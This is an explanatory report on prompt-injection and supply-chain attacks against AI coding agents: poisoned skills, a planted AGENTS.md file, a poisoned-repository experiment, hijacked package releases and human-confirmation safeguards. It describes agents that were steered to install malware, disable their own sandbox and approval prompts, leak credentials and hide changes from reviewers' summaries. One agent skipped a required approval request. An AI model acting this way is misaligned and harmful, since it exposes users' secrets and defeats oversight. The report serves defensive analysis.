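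The main skill files described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only if Paperclip was missing. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and warned against the genuine package. It also told the agent to download, run and then delete a program. The program searched more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and the settings of AI coding tools.

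An approval request could have helped more here than with the Polymarket skills, because the agent itself had to issue the suspicious command. A person who could read the command would have seen that it downloaded code from an unfamiliar address, ran it immediately and then removed the traces. But refusing that command would not have been enough, because the attacker's copy of Paperclip also delivered the same malware when someone used the program and, from 30 July, during installation.

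The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Defenders spotted both within two hours, but the skills went unnoticed for three weeks, until Zenity ran them in a test environment and saw them collecting credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, about 30% of which abused Claude Code and OpenClaw to install malware, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Hundreds of empty package names appeared to be reserved for future attacks.

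### Downloads are not victims

None of these reports gives the number of people whose credentials were stolen. TechRadar's headline mentions victims, but the article says that Zenity could not tell how many there were. The copied Paperclip skills showed more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August, but The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats Zenity's warning that this figure is total downloads across all the skills, not separate people. Someone who installed six of the skills could be counted six times, and some installs date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean.

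The figures for ClawHub are smaller and have similar limits. Antiy recorded 14,285 downloads of the 60 malicious skills still available on 5 February. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found nearly 100 installations of a fake version of ClawHub's command-line tool. Downloading a typical ClawHavoc skill did no harm unless the user or the agent also installed the fake prerequisite, and no source reports how often that happened.

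## Planted instructions: an attempt in October 2026 and an experiment with poisoned repositories

A malicious skill does harm only after someone installs it, but an instruction file such as AGENTS.md only has to be in the folder where an agent starts. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes a file on a customer's computer that contained an instruction to install a known malicious npm package. The coding agent that read the file tried to install it.

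### The attempt on a customer's computer

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. In this case the software stopped a customer's agent that was about to install function-color, a package that npm has since removed. The company traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running.

The file was several pages long (13 KB) and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). A passage near the end presented the installation as tool setup to complete before starting the user's task. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the length and dull tone help the attack, since agents refuse a short request to install a package.

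Neither the agent nor a person stopped the installation. Forever's software recognised the package because other security companies had already documented the campaign behind it. That campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years, during which a check against a list of known malicious packages would have let the package through. It is unclear whether the agent had asked anyone for approval.

It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the campaign delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file started the installation through a macOS program launcher.

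### How the file got there

Nobody knows how the file reached the Downloads folder. Forever's explanation is that a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they do not block a plain text file. Forever built a page that saved an AGENTS.md file this way, and the news site BleepingComputer tried it. David notes that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking but show a notification, while Brave asks first.

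So the route works, but no evidence connects it to this customer. Forever's headline says that attackers are dropping such files from the web, but its evidence doesn't fully support that claim.

Software already on the machine could also have written the file. NVIDIA describes a demonstration in which a compromised code library checked whether it was running under Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the user's programs and leave this change out of the summary for human reviewers. OpenAI replied that the attack does not raise the risk much beyond that of any compromised library. That is fair with respect to access, because a library that can write files can already do a lot of damage. But the attack also let the attacker alter the agent's summary, which is often what a reviewer reads first.

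Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so the figure may include companies where only one employee does this. VPNLab adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. One of Forever's researchers told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded.

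A session in a subfolder can be exposed too. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, reports that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files where it finds no CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file. It looks in the folder where it starts and in every folder above it.

### Forever's tests on Codex and Claude Code

Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file unless it trusts the folder, and it trusts Downloads if the user has run it there before. Forever put the attacker's own file in the Downloads folder of an isolated virtual machine, opened Codex and gave it a task. Whatever the task, Codex first changed its own settings to add a supposed tool server, and the command that started this server installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the command again. Forever reports that the attack worked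 in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in for the package that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package once.

Codex's sandbox blocked network access, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval requests switched off. Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying that the model itself wrote the option that switched them off, while David says that the planted file contained an instruction to use it. Both could be true if the model turned a general instruction into the exact command.

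Forever reports that Claude Code was much harder to fool and that the attack that worked on it was different. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file asking for a small change to the project's settings, supposedly to route requests through the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic and the user's login token to the researchers' server. They used the token to pass as the user with Anthropic's real service. From the next session on, their server could also answer in place of the model and send commands for Claude Code to run. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. In about a fifth, the researchers ran code within the same session.

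Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this one, and often refuses by itself if the change looks wrong. The figures don't support Cornelißen's conclusion that the approval request stopped the attack in half of the cases, because an attempt could also fail if Claude refused before asking anyone. The researchers who wrote the file were also the ones using Claude Code, so the tests don't show how an ordinary user would have answered. Nobody outside Forever, which has a product to sell, has checked the percentages.

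OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, according to VPNLab. Both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever says the two companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

Vendors could do more to protect users. They could show the user every instruction file that an agent loads, which most of the agents that Lee and colleagues examined did not do. They could also require a person's approval before an agent changes settings that outlast the session, as Claude Code already does for the setting in Forever's test. Users who find a planted instruction file have to undo the changed settings and replace their login tokens, since deleting the file does neither.

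### An experiment that varied the user's request

Forever tested one attacker's document and one of its own. Other tests have also found high success rates for planted text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in projects' setup guides led agents to leak sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. Such figures measure how well an attack works. *Beyond the Payload* instead kept the attack fixed and varied what the user asked for and how they worded it.

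The researchers poisoned each of 20 popular repositories, including React and youtube-dl, in two ways. In the direct version, they chose a file that the agent was likely to run and added code that sent a planted secret to an attacker's server. In the indirect version, that file only called a script deeper in the project. Each run took place in an isolated container, where a mock server recorded whether the secret arrived. The language model GPT-4o then judged from the transcript whether the agent had flagged the hostile code, warned the user or refused to run it. Two people labelled 192 of the transcripts by hand and found the same overall share of warnings as GPT-4o.

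The researchers asked the agents to install and run the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature. They worded each of these four tasks in four ways: plain, chatty and vague, very terse, and full of typing errors. They modelled the last three on 635 real requests taken from screenshots on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu. The agents had no extra guidance, a set of ordinary skills, or those skills plus written security rules.

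The experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with the model GPT-5.4, covering 20 repositories and two placements for each combination. The agents could do anything without asking for permission, so the experiment measures what happens when no person checks the commands.

### The task matters more than the wording

The secret reached the attacker's server in 450 (23%) of the 1,917 runs that the researchers could score. Codex warned the user in 226 (12%) of those runs. Both rates depended heavily on the task.

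| Task given to Codex | Secret stolen | User warned |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

In the runs without extra guidance, Codex opened the poisoned file in 72.3% of the test tasks. When it did, the theft still succeeded 51.3% of the time, and Codex warned the user only 11.3% of the time. In the installation tasks, it opened the poisoned file in 86.4% of runs and then warned the user in 35.7%.

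Two runs on axios, a JavaScript library, illustrate the difference. When Codex had to install the project, it read the configuration file, noticed a suspicious installation script and warned the user before running anything. When it had to run the tests, it read the file that set them up, assumed it was part of the test machinery and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without mentioning what the file contained.

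The researchers conclude that an agent's task affects how it reads a file, so that it checks configuration files but simply runs tests. Their design cannot fully show this, because they put the hostile code in a configuration file for installation tasks and in a test file for the other three tasks. The type of file may therefore explain the gap in warnings as well as the task does. Warnings were rarer still when Codex was fixing bugs or adding features, two of the tasks that used a test file.

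The comparison between running tests and fixing a bug doesn't have this problem, because the hostile code was in the same place for both. The theft succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked to have the tests run as when the user asked for a bug fix. Fixing a bug involves reading and editing selected files, and the poisoned one may never be run.

Wording had a much smaller effect. The theft rate was 25.8% for plain requests, 21.1% for chatty ones, 20.5% for terse ones and 26.5% for those with typing errors. Only the terse requests differed from the plain ones by a statistically significant margin, and barely so (p = 0.036). The researchers had also picked the three unusual styles from 15 because their results stood out most in a trial on part of the same material, which tends to exaggerate the differences.

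*Beyond the Payload* gives two contradictory explanations for the effect of terse requests. One is that Codex explores the project more thoroughly when a request leaves much open, and so finds the poisoned files. The other is that Codex does less. The evidence favours the second. In one project, the plain request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, while the terse one led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, and Codex stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. If Codex had been finding more hostile files, it should also have warned more often, but its warning rate fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%. Terse requests therefore look like a poor defence, because they make the user safer only to the extent that the agent leaves work undone.

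The evidence that typing errors distract an agent is weaker. In one pair of runs, Codex read the same poisoned file both times. After the plain request, it found the hostile code and removed it. After the request with typing errors, it decided that the machine lacked Java, installed it and went ahead with the build. Across all the runs, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Warnings that come too late

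The written security rules included bans on running unverified code and a requirement to ask for confirmation before any network request. Compared with ordinary skills alone, the rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The theft rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a change within the margin of error. The researchers say the warning often came during or after the theft.

A rule of this kind is weaker than an approval request because it works only if the model recognises when to ask the user. With an approval request, the software around the agent can hold back a command until a person answers. In this experiment, the agent issued a command to run some tests, and the code that the command started made the network request. An agent could therefore obey the rule for every network command it wrote itself and still leak the secret.

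The researchers also ran about 640 trials with each of three other combinations of agent and model, without extra guidance. Codex did no better with the newer model GPT-5.5, leaking the secret in 23.0% of runs and warning the user in 12.8%. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 leaked it in 7.7% and warned in 6.0%, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 6.6% and warned in 8.5%. Running the tests was the riskiest task for all of them.

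The low rates for Claude Code may not reflect caution. One of the study's tables lists it as completing none of the 610 scored tasks, compared with 37% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Either the scoring was faulty or Claude Code often stopped early. If it stopped before running the tests, it could not have triggered the code inside them. Another table gives a completion rate of 64% for the same Codex runs, which makes a scoring fault more likely.

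### What the user could have noticed

A user's choice of task protects only against code that the agent has not yet run. A poisoned test file does nothing until someone runs the tests, so a person with an unfamiliar repository can lower the risk by asking for a narrow repair first, or by running the tests on a machine that holds no secrets. But an instruction file takes effect as soon as the agent starts. In Forever's tests, Codex changed its settings before starting the task, so a harmless request gave no protection.

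Users can't rely on the agent to warn them in either case. Codex warned the user in fewer than one in ten of the runs that required it to run tests, even though nobody had told it to keep quiet. The file in NVIDIA's demonstration also contained an explicit order to hide the change.

An approval request would have given the user more reason for suspicion in the Downloads folder case than with the poisoned tests. A user who had asked an agent to sort files would have seen it propose a new tool server or an unknown package, and could have refused because neither had anything to do with the job. With the poisoned tests, the request would have shown the command to run the tests, which the user had just asked for.

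## Two hijacked releases of late 2026: when the name on the request is the right one

In two compromises in late 2026, attackers put malicious code into software that people already used and kept the real publisher's name. On 29 October, tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. On 17 November, two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package appeared on PyPI. Users did not have the hint available in the Downloads folder case, where someone who saw the agent propose an unknown package could have wondered what it had to do with sorting files.

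### Microsoft's package on PyPI

The PyPI package agent-framework installs Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, and has almost 200,000 downloads a month. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report for the security company Wiz, dates the first malicious version, 1.26.1, to 20:35 UTC and the second, 1.26.2, to 21:08. Both were gone from PyPI by 21:30. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the attack in a post on 25 November. Someone had published both versions without authorisation, and each contained a program that stole credentials. According to Microsoft, the framework's other packages were clean.

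Both versions added a small file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. A file of this type (.pth) normally tells Python where to look for code, but every time Python starts, it also executes any line in the file that begins with an import command. The stealer therefore ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, even one that never used agent-framework, such as the package installer pip. A block on installation scripts, like the one npm introduced in July, would not have stopped it, because the code ran when Python next started, not during installation. Developers had no error to investigate because, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), the malicious versions still loaded the genuine core of the framework and applications kept working normally.

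The stealer mainly targeted Microsoft's Azure cloud and two services that build and test code automatically, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. According to Read, it collected environment variables with names such as TOKEN or SECRET, searched up to 300 other running programs for similar values, and copied up to 60 credential files. It also requested new Azure access tokens, which Azure issues to programs in its cloud so that they don't need a stored password. The second version also tried to get GitHub Actions identity tokens, which some companies' Azure accounts accept as proof of identity.

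The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) quotes SafeDep's warning that replacing stored secrets does not deal with these new tokens. It is uncertain whether the attacker obtained any. KBY Technologies reports that the security company JFrog found a mistake in the Azure DevOps request that would have made it fail.

The number of victims was probably small. The stealer sent its data to a free web service for inspecting test requests, and Read says the service captured at most 50 uploads. One machine could have sent several, because each start of Python could trigger another upload. At its average rate, the package would have been downloaded about 200 times in 45 minutes, with some of those downloads being older versions. But a single upload from a build server could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

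According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, anyone who installed the package during the attack without specifying an exact version could have received the malware, including through a project that required "1.26 or later". Build servers were at particular risk because they often install a project's packages from scratch and have access to the secrets needed to deploy it. Developers' laptops were also exposed.

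Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* says that the company detected each version within three minutes of publication. But according to KBY Technologies, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after 1.26.1 had been withdrawn, so the attacker could still publish under Microsoft's name.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker gained that ability. Read found no 1.26.1 in Microsoft's source repository, and the release lacked the source archive that Microsoft normally publishes with the installable file. The attacker may therefore have built the release elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. The security company Corgea (2026) cites SafeDep's finding of a similar attack in May, when an attacker used a stolen access token to bypass Microsoft's release process and upload three malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask. Read has not linked the two incidents.

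Microsoft advises affected companies to rebuild their environments and replace any credentials that the stealer could have reached. Rebuilding is safer than uninstalling the package because pip is itself a Python program, and JFrog found that the uninstall command would run the stealer again, according to KBY Technologies.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

The other attack began at one of Cursor's suppliers, Fireworks AI, which runs language models for other companies. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, explains how the attacker got from Fireworks to the marketplace.

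Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding agents' sessions, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models. The attacker obtained the key and copied the records, a few of which still contained credentials. With these, the attacker entered some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials, including one that gave access to the cache that supplies extensions to users. Cursor says that its monitoring detected the intruder and that it began revoking credentials. It lists this step before the malicious extension but gives no date, so it is unclear how long the attacker kept a working credential after Cursor knew of the intrusion.

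The attacker placed the tampered copies directly in the cache. They were never in Open VSX, the public registry that the marketplace uses as its source, so a scan of that registry would have found nothing. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of its notice of 29 October, gives the period as 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours. The affected versions were 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS, and at most 5,000 users received one.

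The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the attacker inserted 66 lines before the extension's genuine code. These lines sent the attacker details of the machine and its user, including the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets. They did not send the variables' values, so the attacker learned which services a developer used but did not get the passwords.

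The code also planted the attacker's SSH key and tried to open a reverse tunnel, which a background script tried to reconnect about every 60 seconds. According to Cursor, the attacker could not have logged in to most machines, because the code first had to turn on the SSH service and the extension rarely had the administrator rights to do so. Developers who already had the service running may still have been exposed. The Hacker News reports no further malware on affected machines.

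OpenSourceMalware made the compromise public, but Cursor does not say who noticed it first. Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the marketplace and had the attacker's server taken offline. By 30 October Anthropic had published a clean version, 2.1.314.

Cursor tells users who installed either version during those hours to look for an SSH key labelled "svc-telemetry". If they find it, they should isolate the machine, remove the key and the background scripts (which keep running without the extension), and decide whether to rebuild. They should also replace every credential the machine could reach, working from a trusted computer.

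### Did agents make these installs?

No source shows an AI agent installing either the package or the extension, though an agent could have installed agent-framework that evening with the same result. Le Monde Informatique points out that people could be exposed to the malware in agent-framework without using an agent. KBY Technologies cites Endor Labs' view that the stealer was written mainly for build servers. Cursor's notices refer to users who installed or updated the extension.

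Agents played a different part in the Cursor breach, where their session records contained the first credentials. Anyone who lets an agent handle a password should therefore also consider where the session record will be stored.

An earlier attack on Microsoft's code did target agents. Ars Technica's *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* reports that in June attackers added credential-stealing code to dozens of Microsoft's open-source packages, and that the code ran when developers opened the packages in coding agents. The security company StepSecurity describes files planted in that attack. In one, the attackers told Cursor's agent that running the malicious program was a required step in project setup. Another made VS Code run the program when someone opened the folder, even without an agent.

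### What the person approving would have seen

Suppose a developer had asked an agent on the evening of 17 November to build something with Microsoft's framework. If the agent needed approval to run commands, the request would have shown a command to install agent-framework. That is the package's real name, and the command would have fetched it from PyPI, the correct source. A developer who looked further would have found a Microsoft support address listed as the author, as in the release feed (PyPI, 2026).

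Checking a name protects against imitations, such as the misspelled versions of ClawHub's name that attackers used in January, because a registry lets only certain accounts publish under a given name. But an attacker who gains the right to publish, or who can replace files after publication, can distribute malicious code under the genuine name. The durabletask attack shows that checking the package's listing more closely may not help either. VPNCentral's *Microsoft DurableTask Python Package Hit by TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack* notes that PyPI listed Microsoft's account as a verified maintainer of that package, and Corgea adds that the listing still linked to Microsoft's genuine repository.

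The developer would have had no good reason to refuse, since rejecting agent-framework on this information would have meant rejecting almost every other package too. Later requests would have been no more informative, because any command that started Python, including one to run the developer's own tests, would have run the stealer.

Many users of the Claude Code extension would not have had to approve the update. Jenn Gile, co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, told The Hacker News that anyone whose Claude Code updated automatically could have received the malicious version.

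### Release age, pinned versions and signatures

Both malicious versions of agent-framework were less than an hour old when people installed them. If an approval request had shown that the version of Microsoft's package was 20 minutes old, a cautious developer could have waited until the next day, and by then PyPI had removed it. Package managers can also enforce such a wait without human confirmation.

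But a recent date is a weak warning for software that changes often. PyPI's feed dates version 1.0.1 of agent-framework to 10 April, and Microsoft published 1.26.0 on 12 November. If Microsoft released every version number in between, a new one came out about every eight days. Developers who often saw "published today" would probably start ignoring it.

Waiting also helps only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Endor Labs found it in agent-framework in three minutes, but the copied Paperclip skills went unnoticed for three weeks. Waiting delays fixes too, so a user who avoided recent versions on 30 October would have missed Anthropic's clean replacement.

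The extension's date might have been misleading anyway. Cursor describes the malicious files as unauthorised copies in its cache, which suggests that genuine releases were also numbered 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. The marketplace might then have shown their dates instead.

A project can instead pin a package by naming the exact version to install. Aikido recommends pinning agent-framework to 1.26.0, and a project that had already done so would have received the clean version throughout the attack. An approver could check whether a command names an exact version or accepts the newest one. But because a pin only preserves an earlier choice, it doesn't protect a developer who adds a package for the first time or asks an agent to update everything. A developer who pinned the newest version during the attack would have pinned the malicious one.

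Requesting an exact version number also does not guarantee what the file contains, so Cursor users who asked for version 2.1.313 could still have received the tampered copy. Pinning a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, would have revealed the change if the hash came from somewhere the attacker could not alter.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key, or a particular build system, produced a file. If the attacker did upload agent-framework directly to PyPI, the release would have lacked a signature from Microsoft's build system, and an installer that required one would have refused it. If Cursor's editor had required Anthropic's signature on the extension, the altered files would have failed the check. It is unclear whether either publisher signed its releases in a way that users' software could have checked.

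Signatures don't help when an attacker gets malicious code into the publisher's release process, because the publisher then signs the malware. Ars Technica describes the Microsoft packages compromised in June as cryptographically verified. StepSecurity traced that attack to a contributor's hijacked account, which had also been used in the attack on durabletask. The Dustmaker malware also publishes infected packages with valid certificates of origin.

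Software can check a hash or a signature in a moment, which few developers could do by hand while an agent waits for an answer. An installer could refuse a file that fails the check and ask for approval only in cases that need judgement, such as a new version of a familiar package with no matching release in its source repository. Read found that discrepancy in agent-framework on the day of the attack. A developer who saw it in the request would have had a reason to wait that they could not get from the name.

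## The argument for human confirmation, and a 2025 flaw repaired by it

Human confirmation means letting an action run only after a person has approved it. The case for it is strong, even though most of the attacks described so far would have shown the user a harmless-looking approval request or none at all. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call human confirmation the most common safeguard for agents whose actions have outside consequences.

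### Why ask a person

The user knows what they asked the agent to do and what they would accept, but a vendor can't write one rule that suits every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency and be too permissive for someone who never wants to share a passport.

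This knowledge can make up for a lack of security training, as in the Downloads folder case, where the proposed installation had nothing to do with the user's task.

The user or their employer also bears the loss if an attacker empties a cryptocurrency wallet or deletes a company's servers, so they have a good claim to decide which risks the agent takes. Reading a confirmation request usually takes seconds, while replacing every credential on a laptop can take days.

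Confirmation is most valuable just before an irreversible action. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, describe a user who asks an agent to clean up old files. Before the agent deletes anything, a dialog lists the files, and the user can spot one that should stay. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) recommends sorting actions by whether they can be reversed. It cites a study in which asking for confirmation at irreversible steps cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred this to being asked at every step or only at the end. Exfiltration is also irreversible, because the attacker keeps a copy of the data.

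Finally, an attacker has to deceive a person as well as a model. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, the software around the model, enforces the permission rules. Hostile text in a file can change what the model tries to do, but it can't by itself stop the software from asking for confirmation. If an attack fools the agent in half of all attempts, and a person wrongly approves 40% of the resulting requests, the attack succeeds in 20% of attempts.

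That calculation assumes the two mistakes are unrelated, which they often aren't. In the Mozilla demonstration, the setup notes that convinced Claude Code would probably have convinced a developer too. A second check helps most when the person has information the agent lacks, such as what the person wants.

### What the Model Context Protocol asks for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP has become the de facto standard for connecting AI systems to other services. An MCP server offers tools, such as a database search, and the host (the application the user works in) calls a tool when the model generates a request for it.

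The overview of the Model Context Protocol contains what looks like a strict rule: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." It also says that users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. The wording is the same in the November 2025 revision and the draft of the July 2026 revision.

The rule isn't binding under the specification's own convention, which treats words such as "must" as binding only in capitals, because here the word is in lower case. The maintainers also concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and recommend that developers build consent into their applications. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which is more detailed, likewise only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It advises applications to show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server,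 so that the user can catch data that shouldn't be sent, but each developer may choose how to do this.

MCP can't enforce consent because a server receives only a message naming a tool and its inputs, so it can't tell whether a person approved the call. Ou found in February 2026 that MCP had no standard message for requesting approval, so every application had to invent its own method. Under the July revision, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, and the application repeats the call once it has that input. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how a server can use this to wait for a person's decision. A legitimate server could use it to have the user confirm a payment, but a malicious server would skip the request.

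Servers can also label their tools as read-only or destructive, and an application may skip the approval request for a tool labeled read-only. A server can, however, apply the read-only label to a tool that deletes files. The maintainers therefore tell application developers to distrust labels from untrusted servers and to rely on network controls or sandboxes for firm guarantees. The maintainers also report that many developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more detailed labels.

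Installing a server on the user's own computer makes the same problem more serious, because it means running someone else's code. A Model Context Protocol proposal requires applications to ask for consent before such an installation and warns that users will see dialogs "where none existed before".

### The lookup commands that Claude Code ran without asking

A 2025 flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284, is the best evidence for human confirmation because the flaw was a missing confirmation request. Claude Code normally asked the user before running a shell command, but it skipped this step for a built-in list of supposedly safe commands. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger reports finding that the list included a few commands for looking up other machines on a network. A lookup sends traffic out of the computer, and an attacker could make that traffic carry data.

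Claude Code also read files in the project folder without asking. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a file, wait for Claude Code to read it, and receive secrets such as API keys from another file, all without the user seeing an approval request. Claude refused Rehberger's first, direct attempts but complied when the purpose was less obvious, so its refusals offered only partial protection.

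Rehberger proposed taking the lookup commands off the list, so that a person would have to approve them. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025, rated the flaw as high severity (7.1 out of 10) and reported a fix on 6 June. Users may have had the fix earlier, because it is in version 1.0.4, which Anthropic's changelog dates to 28 May. Claude Code updates itself by default, so most users would have received the fix automatically. MITRE maintains the catalogue of known flaws, and its record of this one includes an assessment from August 2025 that lists no exploitation.

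Anthropic has not published a description of the change. The changelog entry for version 1.0.4 mentions only a bug in how Claude Code handled error messages from MCP tools. The public advisory, OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which suggests but doesn't confirm that Anthropic shortened the list. Claude Code's documentation from November 2026 names commands that run without a permission request. Most of them list, read or search files, and none looks up other machines. The documentation may not name every such command, but Anthropic very probably did what Rehberger proposed.

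If so, the fix addressed one of the leak's two steps. Claude Code can still read a project's files without asking, but in Manual mode it has to ask before it runs a lookup. A developer who asked for a code review and then saw a request to contact an unfamiliar machine would have had good reason to refuse. But since Auto mode became the default, an automated reviewer has made this decision for many users.

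Anthropic has also had to correct other parts of the list. A command that shows running programs now triggers a confirmation request if it might also print environment variables, a check that Anthropic extended in version 2.1.290. On Windows, a command that only reads a file triggers a request if the file is at a network address, because opening it can send the user's Windows credentials to the machine at that address. Both commands appear only to read something but can expose a secret, so the reliability of a list of safe commands depends on how well the people who write it know what each command can do.

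CVE-2025-55284 is strong evidence that an attacker can get in unnoticed when an agent doesn't ask for confirmation, but weaker evidence that asking keeps the attacker out. That depends on how people answer, which Anthropic later tested with 1,053 participants.

### Five conditions for confirmation to prevent harm

An approval request prevents harm only if five conditions hold. The request must come before the harm and show what will happen, the person must pay attention to it and be able to tell dangerous actions from routine ones, and refusing must stop the action. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time.

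#### The request comes before the harm

A person may have given approval long before the harm, for something that has since changed. The NSA warns that a server the user has already connected can often gain new abilities, or access to more data, without a new request. It cites a demonstration in which researchers connected a second, malicious server to an application that also used an MCP add-on for the messaging app WhatsApp. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then replaced that instruction with a malicious one after its second use. The application then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

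Sometimes an agent acts without requesting confirmation. Michael and Roesner tested Claude's chatbot in mid-2026 with a tool set to "Needs approval", and it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An unsent draft does little damage, but the only stricter setting blocked the tool altogether.

#### The request shows what will happen

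Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is ordinary. The user ruled out this transfer at the start, but the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

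The same gap exists in coding, where a request for approval to run a project's tests would not reveal hostile code like that in *Beyond the Payload*. A redesigned request could include some of the missing history, but it would still have to match what the computer does next. Researchers have shown that the action a person approves can differ from the action that runs, as Hossain and colleagues note.

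#### The person attends to it

Michael and Roesner point out that people who receive many requests tend to grant too much. Habituation can happen even without an attacker. Some products offer few ways to reduce the number of requests. In ChatGPT's chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance.

An attacker who can steer an agent could also exploit this by making it produce dozens of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. Ou notes that a 2025 security guide by the software company Rippling lists such flooding as a threat. Ou also cites Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval carries risks similar to those of one that needs none.

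A single inattentive approval can have lasting effects. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, one option is "Yes, and don't ask again". Choosing it saves a rule that allows that command in every later session in the repository. If an attacker adds malicious code to the test files a month later, the agent can run it without asking.

#### The person can tell danger from routine

The lookup commands in CVE-2025-55284 are a hard case for human confirmation, because Anthropic itself had classed them as safe. A user asked to approve one might have needed to recognize a danger that the product's own developers had missed. But the developers had to judge the commands in general, while the user would have seen the specific lookup the agent was about to run and might have noticed an unfamiliar destination.

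The request involving Microsoft's hijacked agent-framework package didn't include even that much information. A security expert who read all of it would have had no better grounds for refusing than a beginner.

#### Refusal stops the act

If a Claude Code user answers No without a comment, the agent normally stops and waits. If the user adds a comment, Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model continues working. This is useful when the user wants the same job done differently. But an agent under an attacker's influence might look for another way to get the same result, perhaps through a command that an allow rule already permits.

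A standing ban on a command can similarly miss the same command written in a different form. According to Ou, Cursor abandoned its list of forbidden commands after people found four ways around it.

Users may also be unable to withdraw an approval they regret. Michael and Roesner examined Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, in mid-2026. Once they had let it read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. The only remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

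Even a refusal that works may block only one of several routes, as with the copied Paperclip skills.

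## What developers do with approval requests

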